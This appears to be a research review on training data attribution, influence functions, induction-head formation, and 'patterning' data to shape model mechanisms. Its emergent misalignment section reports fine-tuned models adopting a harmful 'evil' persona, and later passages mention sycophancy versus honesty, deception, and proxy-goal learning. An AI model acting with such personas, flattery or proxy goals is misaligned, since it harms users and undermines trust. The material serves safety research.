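The highest-scoring sequences were full of repetition. Many were in LaTeX, a format for scientific documents, or XML, a format for structured data. One was a settings file for the colours of a computer terminal, with a long, nearly identical block of encoded data for each colour. Others were program code, database rows or meaningless strings, such as "Aczg" over and over. The top tenth of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence.

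This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repetition produces induction heads only if it helps predict what comes next. In a settings file, the text after a repeated tag is nearly always the same as before. But repeated phrases do not explain the whole effect. Chen and colleagues also inserted text that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as their selected sequences and was matched to them for subject area and unpredictability. This text strengthened the head less than the selected sequences did.

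Pipelines such as the one for Olmo 3 remove garbled and repetitive web pages because they look worthless. These filters may therefore remove some of the text that most speeds up the formation of induction heads. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not test a quality filter.

Masking or duplicating the sequences selected for one induction head also changed the other induction heads. These sequences scored about ten times higher for other induction heads than for heads with different functions. The method therefore seems to find text that supports the mechanism in general. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost their induction behaviour after an intervention while others became stronger, so measuring one head can give a misleading picture of the whole model.

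The same interventions changed in-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the first 50. The model used its context less when they suppressed induction heads by masking text, and more when they accelerated the heads by duplicating text. This supports the link Olsson and colleagues found, but the interventions changed the data and not just the heads, so repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through other components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

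They also used the results to design new training text. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences from the smallest model and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their structure. This produced about 900 patterns, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction-head score at the end of the measured period by 12.3 per cent in the 14-million-parameter model, 10.8 per cent in the 31-million, 15.8 per cent in the 70-million and 9.8 per cent in the 160-million. The models did not get measurably worse at predicting text in general or recalling facts. Patterns taken from the 160-million-parameter model itself raised its score by only 2.6 per cent, so the smallest model was the better source of patterns in this case.

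### Faster formation, same final strength

All these interventions changed how quickly the heads formed, but the heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without the high-scoring sequences. The gains from synthetic text were also measured after only a short period, so they are better understood as a head start than as a permanently stronger mechanism.

Further tests showed that no small set of documents is necessary. High-scoring sequences occurred evenly throughout the period, with no cluster just before the head appeared. Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring sequences from earlier or later, and the replacements worked about equally well. The head continued to grow when they masked a random 95 per cent of sequences during the period. They conclude that evidence for copying accumulates steadily across the corpus until the head forms quite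 suddenly, and that repetitive text contains a higher density of this evidence.

Saying that particular documents formed the induction head is misleading, because without them, other documents would have formed it a little later. Susceptibilities measure how a mechanism responds to a shift in the whole data mixture, which is more useful to know when many different documents can form the mechanism.

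This limits what deletion can achieve. Removing a tenth of the most helpful text for a short time only delays an induction head, and pretraining continues long after that. Changing a property of the entire corpus can have a larger effect. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, it could prevent induction heads from forming at all. Induction heads are also unusual because they improve predictions on almost any text. A mechanism useful for only one kind of document may depend much more on that kind, but Chen and colleagues did not retrain models to test such a mechanism.

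They also applied the scoring to two larger models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top-scoring sequences for these models contained more abstract repetition, such as lists of numbered television episodes and tables of months with values. This resembles the trend towards abstraction that Grosse and colleagues found. However, the larger models were not retrained, so these sequences are only candidates for what shaped the heads.

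### How reliable are the rankings?

Retraining is expensive, so most studies of large models have to trust the influence scores. Two evaluations from November 2026 suggest that the scores are informative but that the top-ranked documents are often not the ones a researcher would expect.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on cases where they knew which training sentences the model had learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models on the same text without any sentence that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because success on these items depended on the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly among five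 million candidates.

To isolate the pattern, the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on a correct example, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus their influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For the largest models, the table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern or fact, alongside the same share for BM25, a standard formula for keyword search.

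| What the model had learned | Example | Share of top ten, best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | There are few cars. | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in certain questions | Which girls ran? | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative context | I'm not playing anymore. | At most 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | 30% | 100% |
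| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | At most 35% | Worse |

Keyword search does perfectly on reflexive pronouns because it only has to find the word "himself". The low scores for influence functions are not all due to errors, since many of the other top sentences contained related grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee", that could have helped the model learn the pattern. For facts, 66 per cent of the top sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names involved, for instance Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently had other ways to reach many of the answers.

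The study therefore tests whether the top-ranked documents contain the expected content, not whether removing them would change the model. A researcher who reads only the top ten documents for a fact may not find it stated there. The results also support using the Hessian. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the corrected curvatures, performed best on all four grammatical patterns, and the method with no Hessian performed worst throughout. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

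Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared how 12 methods ranked documents, using 35 fine-tuned models and 1,000 documents for each model. The methods belonged to four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little correlation. One method's scores often predicted better than chance (50 per cent) which of two documents another method would rank higher, but the accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within a family.

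Even within the gradient family, overall rankings with and without the Hessian were almost uncorrelated, although the scores from one method could predict many of the other's pairwise choices. The methods are therefore not interchangeable. For example, a developer who shortlisted documents by shared words before applying influence functions could discard many of the documents that influence functions would have chosen. The comparison cannot show which method is right, and its figures may differ for pretraining because it used fine-tuned models.

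Retraining without one document is not a perfect standard either, because the effect of one document is tiny and easily lost in chance differences between runs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can match such retraining results more closely without getting better at finding relevant documents. Removing many documents at once gives a clearer signal, as it did for Chen and colleagues, but the documents' combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate influences. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data.

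*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. It also notes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, and that attribution's particular strength is explaining why some examples matter. The synthetic text of Chen and colleagues fits this view, because they extracted a general pattern from the high-scoring sequences instead of simply repeating them.

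### Emergent misalignment

Attribution is most directly relevant to safety when the behaviour it traces is harmful. The best-known test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect.

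Two studies from 2026 trace emergent misalignment to individual training examples, but only in fine-tuning data. They search thousands of examples, whereas a search of pretraining data would involve billions of documents. A leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already represents from earlier training. If so, part of the cause is the pretraining text that created this representation, and neither study looks for that text.

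Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address the problem that influence functions often select text that shares words with the test answer. In one of their examples, a misaligned model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Like Chen and colleagues, they replaced the test loss with an internal measurement. They took a feature direction *v* for an "evil" persona and measured how strongly the model's activation *h* pointed along it:

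*f* = *v* · *h*

For the same answer, this version pointed to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets, each made up of half good and half bad examples. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models and had another language model rate the answers. Removing these examples reduced the harmful behaviour on every dataset, and the concept-based ranking generally worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a more harmful model than training on everything. For example, training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, while training on only its top-ranked examples produced a score about ten times higher.

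They also derived faster versions. Leaving out the Hessian and the terms that connect activations to parameters reduces the method to comparing *v* with the model's activations on each training example. The simplest version, called the vector filter, ranked 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. The filter worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistaken mathematics, where the link to harmful behaviour is less obvious.

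On OpenAssistant, a collection of real assistant conversations, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a score for conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same ability score but an "evil" score of 0.8. Kowal and colleagues used the model's internals to choose the data but judged the retrained models by their answers, so the results do not show whether filtering weakened the persona's representation or only made the model less likely to act on it.

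In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 45 per cent of test questions. They then tried different ways of removing a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the random starting values and data order.

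| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard, a safety classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

So removing the wrong harmful examples can make a model more misaligned. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment, even in the middle of the rankings. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential. Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned the narrow task, since models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often.

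A filter based on these rankings would still be a weak defence. Removing the worst fifth of examples lowered misalignment by only five points, and training only on low-influence examples still produced a misaligned model. The simpler method without the Hessian did nearly as well as EK-FAC here, although it did poorly on the grammar tests. Because it is faster, it may be worth using for some fine-tuning problems, but not for every kind of attribution.

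Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made certain examples so influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Which examples were most influential also depended on the model. Influence scores from other models helped filter the data for Olmo 3, but usually less than its own scores did. On the career and education datasets, the scores of different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from different runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Because a list of the most harmful examples for one model is an unreliable guide for another, a developer would need to recompute the scores for each new model.

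## Can data be chosen in advance to produce a wanted mechanism?

Attribution is the search for the data that formed a given mechanism. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) addresses the reverse problem of calculating what training data would produce a mechanism that a developer specifies. The method, also called patterning, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Wang and Murfet measure how a model's internal structure responds to small changes in the data, then solve for the change that should give the response they want.

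### From data to structure and back

Wang and Murfet describe a model's structure by looking at the parameter settings around it. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is a probability distribution over all possible settings, with more probability on those that predict the training data well. Near a trained model, the posterior covers the settings that predict almost as well as the model does, and its shape depends on how the model computes. A slight change to a weight raises the loss if a circuit relies on the weight's exact value, while weights that no circuit relies on can change freely.

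The method has four steps:

1. **Choose structural coordinates.** An observable is any number that can be calculated from a model's parameters, and a structural coordinate *μ* is the average of an observable over the posterior near the trained model. For an attention head, Wang and Murfet use the rise in loss when that head's weights change and all the others stay fixed. A low average means that the head's weights have a lot of slack.
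2. **Sample nearby models.** Starting from the trained model, take many small training steps with random noise added and a constant pull back towards the starting point. At each sampled setting, record the observables and the loss on every token of interest.
3. **Calculate susceptibilities.** A susceptibility *χ* is the rate at which a structural coordinate changes when the training data shift slightly.
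4. **Invert.** Work out which shift in the data would produce the desired change in the coordinates.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, who developed susceptibilities for language models, give the example of shifting the Pile, an open training corpus, towards program code or legal text and measuring how each component responds. The shift can also be as small as extra weight on a single token. In that case, apart from a constant factor,

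*χ* = −Cov(observable, loss on that token − average loss)

Here Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Extra weight on a token moves the posterior towards settings with low loss on that token. If the observable also tends to be low at those settings, its average falls, hence the minus sign. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, but they use sampling instead of the inverse Hessian, so they do not assume that the model has a single best set of parameters.

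Arranging the susceptibilities in a table, with one row per coordinate and one column per piece of data, gives the central relation:

d*μ* = *χ* d*h*

The list d*h* contains the change in weight for each piece of data, and d*μ* contains the resulting change in each coordinate. To choose data, Wang and Murfet turn the relation around:

d*h* = *χ*† d*μ*

The symbol *χ*† stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse to tables that are not square. There are usually far more pieces of data than coordinates, so many different reweightings would have the same effect, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest. Both equations are exact only for infinitely small changes, so experiments are needed to find out whether they still help with changes large enough to matter.

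### Strengthening or blocking an induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control an induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks, so its susceptibility table has 16 rows, one per head. A standard decomposition splits the table into pairs that each link a pattern across heads to a pattern across tokens. The second-strongest pair separates the induction circuit from the rest of the model, and tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other text. In one biology abstract, rare technical terms stood out from their second appearance onwards. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that susceptibilities distinguish the heads of the induction circuit in four models trained from different random seeds.

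If the target is one of these patterns across heads, the equation's solution is simply to reweight the data along the matching pattern across tokens. The researchers therefore retrained the model with different weights on the loss of the tokens most strongly linked to induction. Tokens with no such link kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models per setting for about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit normally forms.

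| Weight on induction tokens | What formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Induction heads formed earlier and became stronger |
| 4 | Induction heads formed earlier and became stronger, and there were often three |

Previous-token heads, which perform the first step of the circuit, followed a similar pattern. Wang and Murfet measured the attention heads directly, so the experiment is evidence about a mechanism as well as behaviour.

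The intervention also affected other parts of the model. With a weight of 0, the heads responded differently to word fragments, numbers and opening brackets. The model trained in the ordinary way predicted the original text best, so even strengthening the induction circuits reduced general performance somewhat. None of the four settings gave a weight of 0 to an equal number of random tokens or to repeated words picked by hand, so the comparison does not establish that susceptibilities choose better tokens than a simple search for repetition would.

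Chen and colleagues masked influential sequences for a short part of training, which only delayed induction heads. Wang and Murfet gave zero weight to every strongly inductive token, in every document and for the whole run. This most likely had a larger effect because it left the model hardly any text from which to learn copying. That explanation fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that no induction heads form when too few passages contain repetition. However, the experiments used different models, and nobody has compared the two interventions on the same one.

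Wang and Murfet also created a new structure by editing the training text by hand. A map of the original model's susceptibilities contains a fin-shaped group of space characters, arranged by how many other spaces come before them. When the researchers shortened every run of spaces in the corpus to one space and retrained the model, it no longer had a coherent fin. They then replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a similar fin appeared for brackets. This shows that adding a pattern to the data can create new organisation, although a shape on a map is not an identified circuit and the researchers did not use the equation to make these edits.

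### Why the less constrained solution wins

The induction experiment made one circuit stronger or weaker. It is harder to control which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training data perfectly. To control this, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, *λ*, which measures how tightly constrained a solution is.

Near a solution, the parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance *ε* of the minimum form a region. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* to the power *λ*. For a model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, and a loss of *u*² + *v*², the region is a disc with area π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the contrasting example of a loss of (*u* + *v*)². Here *u* can rise without changing the loss if *v*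 falls by the same amount. The region is therefore a strip whose width shrinks in proportion to the square root of *ε*, and *λ* is 1/2.

The less constrained solution occupies much more of the parameter space, so the posterior favours it. For two solutions A and B and *n* training examples, the leading terms are

log(odds of A over B) ≈ *n*(*L*_B − *L*_A) + (*λ*_B − *λ*_A) log *n*

where *L* is the average loss on the training data. If the losses are equal, the first term disappears and the odds are *n* to the power of the gap in *λ*. With 10,000 examples and a gap of 2, that is 10,000², or about 10⁸ to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient.

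A difference in loss of only about 0.0018 per example would cancel this advantage, because 10,000 × 0.0018 and 2 × log 10,000 are both about 18. The coefficient therefore determines which solution is favoured only when the two losses are very nearly the same. But the coefficient also depends on the data, so a developer can change it. To favour solution A, the developer looks for data that lower A's coefficient or raise B's.

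### Counting brackets or matching them

Wang and Murfet tested this on a task designed by Li and colleagues, in which a small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested. One rule for deciding this checks the nesting itself, and the other, called equal-count, only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones.

| Sequence | Nested rule | Equal-count rule | Where it appears |
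|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
| (()))) | Reject | Reject | Training |
| ))(( | Reject | Accept | Out-of-distribution test only |

A model can get every training example right either by checking nesting or by counting, because the two rules give the same answer on all of them. On the out-of-distribution test, a model that checks nesting has accuracy near 1, while one that counts has accuracy near 0.

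A made-up example with two training sequences illustrates the calculation. The table gives the rate at which each rule's local learning coefficient changes as a sequence gets more weight.

| | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nested rule | 0 | 2 |
| Equal-count rule | 1 | 0 |

A developer who wants the nested rule could aim to lower its coefficient by 1 and raise the other by 1, so the target d*μ* is (−1, +1). This gives two equations:

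0 × d*h*₁ + 2 × d*h*₂ = −1

1 × d*h*₁ + 0 × d*h*₂ = +1

The answer is d*h* = (1, −0.5), so the developer should raise the weight of the first sequence by 1 and lower the weight of the second by 0.5. If the dataset also contained a copy of the first sequence, the pseudoinverse would raise the weight of each copy by 0.5, because it treats two changes of 0.5 as a smaller intervention than a single change of 1.

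In the experiment, Wang and Murfet used a shortcut and ranked sequences by the gap between each sequence's two susceptibilities. This matches the full calculation only if the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large. In the example, the gap would be (1, −2), which has the right signs but the wrong proportions.

They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences on 30 models that Li and colleagues had already trained. They then averaged the results over the three models that scored highest on the out-of-distribution test and the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

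- "Almost nested" sequences, such as (()))), are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Wang and Murfet predicted that extra weight on them would raise the coefficient of the nested rule.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other and, read from left to right, have usually had more closing than opening brackets so far. The researchers expected extra weight on these to raise the coefficient of the equal-count rule.

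This choice was partly a matter of judgement. The sequences most strongly linked to the equal-count rule were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so the researchers used incorrect sequences that were almost as strongly linked to it and easier to describe. They generated about 19,000 new sequences of each kind, added several copies of each to the training set, and removed some of the other incorrect sequences. Both rules still gave the same answer on every training example. The researchers then trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten random seeds and ten data orders.

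| Training data | Intended effect on the coefficients | Measured effect | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Raise the nested rule's | Nested rule's rose, equal-count's barely changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Raise the equal-count rule's | Both fell, the nested rule's by much more | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The second moved the models towards the nested rule, but it did so by making the nested solution less constrained, when the plan was to make the equal-count solution more constrained. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear relation to hold. Errors like this make the method hard to rely on, because the same error could push another model in the wrong direction.

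Patterning worked better in the less useful direction. It eliminated the rule that generalises correctly, but when used to promote that rule, it raised average accuracy only to about a half. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to almost-nested sequences being rarer than almost-equal ones. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so adding thousands of almost-nested sequences changes the data more. They used each retrained model's answers to infer which rule it had learned, and did not trace its circuits.

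Patterning is less direct than adding examples that distinguish the rules, as Ahuja and colleagues did for grammar. If a developer can write sequences like ))(( and label them correctly, the obvious solution is to add them to the training set. Patterning would be more useful where nobody can produce such examples, or where nobody knows the right answer.

### A larger test on reward models

Murfet and others have since applied the method to a practical problem with reward models, which score an assistant's answers. Developers use these scores in post-training to teach the assistant what to write. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Across open datasets, the preferred answer is the longer one 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and reward models amplify this into a strong preference for length.

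Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove such biases from a reward model based on Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They took their coordinates from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one in Easy comparisons, the reverse is true in Hard comparisons, and the styles match in Normal ones. They set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and retrained the model with five random seeds.

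| Comparison | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17, so style had much less influence on the scores. But accuracy on Normal comparisons did not improve, which means the model got no better at judging content. The gap closed completely in ordinary conversation but stayed at about 44 points on programming questions.

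Wang and colleagues also used the weights to trace a harmful side effect. RM-Bench includes questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy comparisons for these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. They suspected that the method, which penalises length, had reduced the weight of training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which the preferred answer was at least twice as long as the refusal, with an average weight of 0.27. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on Hard comparisons remained.

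They also tried a more detailed target with 15 coordinates, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. This almost eliminated the side effect, but it reduced the gain on Hard comparisons from 14.2 points to 10.2. It also increased the drop in accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, from 1.4 points to 4.3.

The weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. The Gemma 2 results are more encouraging than those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that influence scores transferred poorly between models. They suggest that a developer could do the compute-intensive measurements on a small model from the same family.

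This study is evidence that the inversion can work in a model thousands of times larger than the first. It is much weaker evidence that developers can choose a mechanism, because the coordinates were average losses on a benchmark, not properties of an identified circuit. The researchers argue that these averages reflect how the model computes its scores, but they did not examine its components to check. They also reweighted preference pairs rather than pretraining text, and used the same benchmark to set the target and measure success. For this particular bias, SteerRM is a simpler alternative that suppresses formatting features while a reward model runs and needs no retraining. It has improved other models' results on Hard comparisons by up to 13.2 points.

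### What the equation cannot do

Some targets are impossible to reach. Suppose that in the two-sequence example both rows of the table were (1, 2). Every reweighting would then change both coefficients by the same amount, so none could raise one while lowering the other. If the rows were almost the same, say (1, 2) for the nested rule and (1, 2.1) for equal-count, the equation would have a solution, (−41, +20), but it would move the first sequence's weight from 1 to −40, far outside the range where the linear relation could hold.

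Small measurement errors can also change the answer a great deal. If the 2.1 were measured as 2.2, the answer would become (−21, +10), about half the size. Wang and colleagues cite a warning from Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, that accurate estimates of the susceptibilities do not guarantee an accurate pseudoinverse. A modified inverse that limits extreme weights has better statistical guarantees, but the reward-model study did not use it. In that study, 5.3 per cent of the weights were negative, and the researchers handled these by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, which is not possible with ordinary pretraining text because it has no such pairs.

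Two mechanisms that respond alike to nearly all text would produce almost identical rows. This may be true of honesty and telling readers what they want to hear, since the two differ only where the truth is unwelcome. If so, patterning would be poorly suited to separating these mechanisms, which safety researchers especially want to tell apart.

The theory also describes the posterior, whereas real training uses gradient descent, which follows a single path from a random starting point. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, but they call this a hypothesis, and their results only partly support it. The bracket dataset has 200,000 examples, so even a gap of 1 between the coefficients should give odds of 200,000 to 1, and nearly every run should learn the same rule. But when trained on the original data, most models learned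 to count and some learned to check nesting. Either the coefficients were almost equal or chance had a large influence on training, as it did in the grammar experiments.

It is also uncertain how well the measurements reflect mechanisms in larger models. Ji and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, using a bracket-completion circuit they had identified separately by switching components off. They found that the standard sampling method, at its usual settings, moves each weight by several times its own size, so the sampled models make different predictions from the one under study. A stronger pull towards the original parameters prevents this, but the estimate then contains almost no information about the data.

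Ji and colleagues therefore measured only the region where the predictions stay the same. Between successive checkpoints, changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component correlated at 0.51 with changes in how much the component mattered to the task. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the local learning coefficient, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. So the geometry of the loss contains some information about mechanisms, but not enough to replace direct tests of a circuit.

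The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to improve for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components grows linearly. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or adjusting the data only during short critical periods. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, measuring fewer than 75,000 pairs of answers took about 2,000 hours of processor time on B200 chips, and those pairs contain a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus.

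Even if the measurements were accurate and took little compute, a developer would still need to know which mechanism to aim for. In the induction experiment, the researchers measured susceptibilities in a model that already had the circuit, and in the bracket experiment they needed models that had already learned each rule. Resolution, a research organisation that Murfet helped to found, acknowledges that singular learning theory may provide ways to control a model but not the right settings for them.

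Wang and Murfet propose targets that might not need a complete description of the mechanism, such as having no component that responds to patterns of deception in the data. This would still require a reliable collection of deceptive text, and a model that met the target might also fail to recognise deception by others. They also discuss an agent that is rewarded for finding cheese, which is usually in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler solution than "go to the cheese", and patterning could in principle make the corner solution less favoured. But someone would first have to notice that the agent might learn to go to the corner, and then find or train an agent that does.

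## What in the data gives a concept a clear internal representation?

Patterning needs a target mechanism, and nobody can yet specify one for honesty. A more modest aim is to choose data that lead a model to represent concepts such as truth or harm in a form researchers can read. Linear probes and steering work poorly on a concept that has no clear feature direction. If dishonesty had none, a probe for it would miss cases and raise false alarms. Whether a concept gets a clear direction seems to depend partly on how often the corpus mentions the relevant things together, and partly on which kinds of statement occur near each other.

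### Frequent facts

Frequency is easiest to study with simple facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, divided each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, plays, trumpet. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model passes its activations through many nonlinear layers before it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, one linear formula gives nearly the same result:

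*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation vector for the subject in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector, from which the model predicts the object. The same matrix *W* and offset *b* have to work for every musician. The researchers estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples by measuring how small changes in *s* affect *o* and averaging the results.

They scored each formula on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the formula predicts the same word as the model. Causality is how often using the formula to edit the subject's vector makes the model give the intended answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They relied mainly on causality because a barely trained model may predict the same word for every subject, which a formula can easily match.

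They applied this to 24 relations in three open models, and counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training data. The more often they did, the higher the causality score, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Above a certain average count, relations were almost perfectly linear, with causality above 0.9:

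| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

Larger models may need fewer examples, though three models are too few to be sure. The researchers also examined the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Relations that passed the threshold early in training were very likely to be linear already, so the number of examples mattered more than the stage of training.

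A model can give correct answers without a linear representation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the causality score was only 44 per cent. Each star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a model could be capable in a subject that is rare in its training data, where linear tools work badly.

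The causality score comes from intervening on a trained model, but its link to frequency in the corpus is only a correlation. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain models with altered frequencies, because of the cost. Frequent facts may also appear in more varied wording or belong to simpler relations, and either could explain the correlation. The correlation was only 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, although co-occurrence counts are a poorer measure of how often text expresses this kind of knowledge.

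### Inferring what a hidden corpus contained

Many developers release a model's parameters but not its training data. Merullo and colleagues therefore tried to estimate word frequencies in the training data from a model's linear representations. They fitted a regression on OLMo-7B, whose corpus is public, and used it to predict how often various objects occurred in GPT-J's corpus. The prediction was within a factor of ten for 65 per cent of objects, compared with 42 per cent for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers, and 31 per cent for always guessing the average. When they fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B, the figures were 49, 41 and 41 per cent.

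Individual estimates could be far off. The regression predicted nearly a million occurrences of the constellation Boötes, which occurred 2,817 times, though it predicted 59 for Caroline Bright, the mother of actor Will Smith, when the true count was 48. For Princess Diana, whose name occurred 27,094 times, the estimate was 5,826 when the question concerned Prince William and 131 when it concerned Prince Harry. Predictions of how often two names occurred together were barely better than guessing the average. An auditor might use this method to check whether a corpus covered a subject heavily, but not to establish that it contained a particular document.

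### Why predicting text could require a representation of truth

Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones on many topics, even though truth has no subject and object whose occurrences can be counted in the data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

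The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1 per cent of these events were false, but two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is modest because the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the article is truthful, and news is only a small part of a web corpus.

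A small example shows how much a model could gain. Suppose every passage has the form "The capital of France is __. The capital of Japan is __." In half the passages both answers are correct, and in the other half both are chosen at random from 100 cities. The model has already memorised the capitals and must predict the second answer. Its loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the city that appears.

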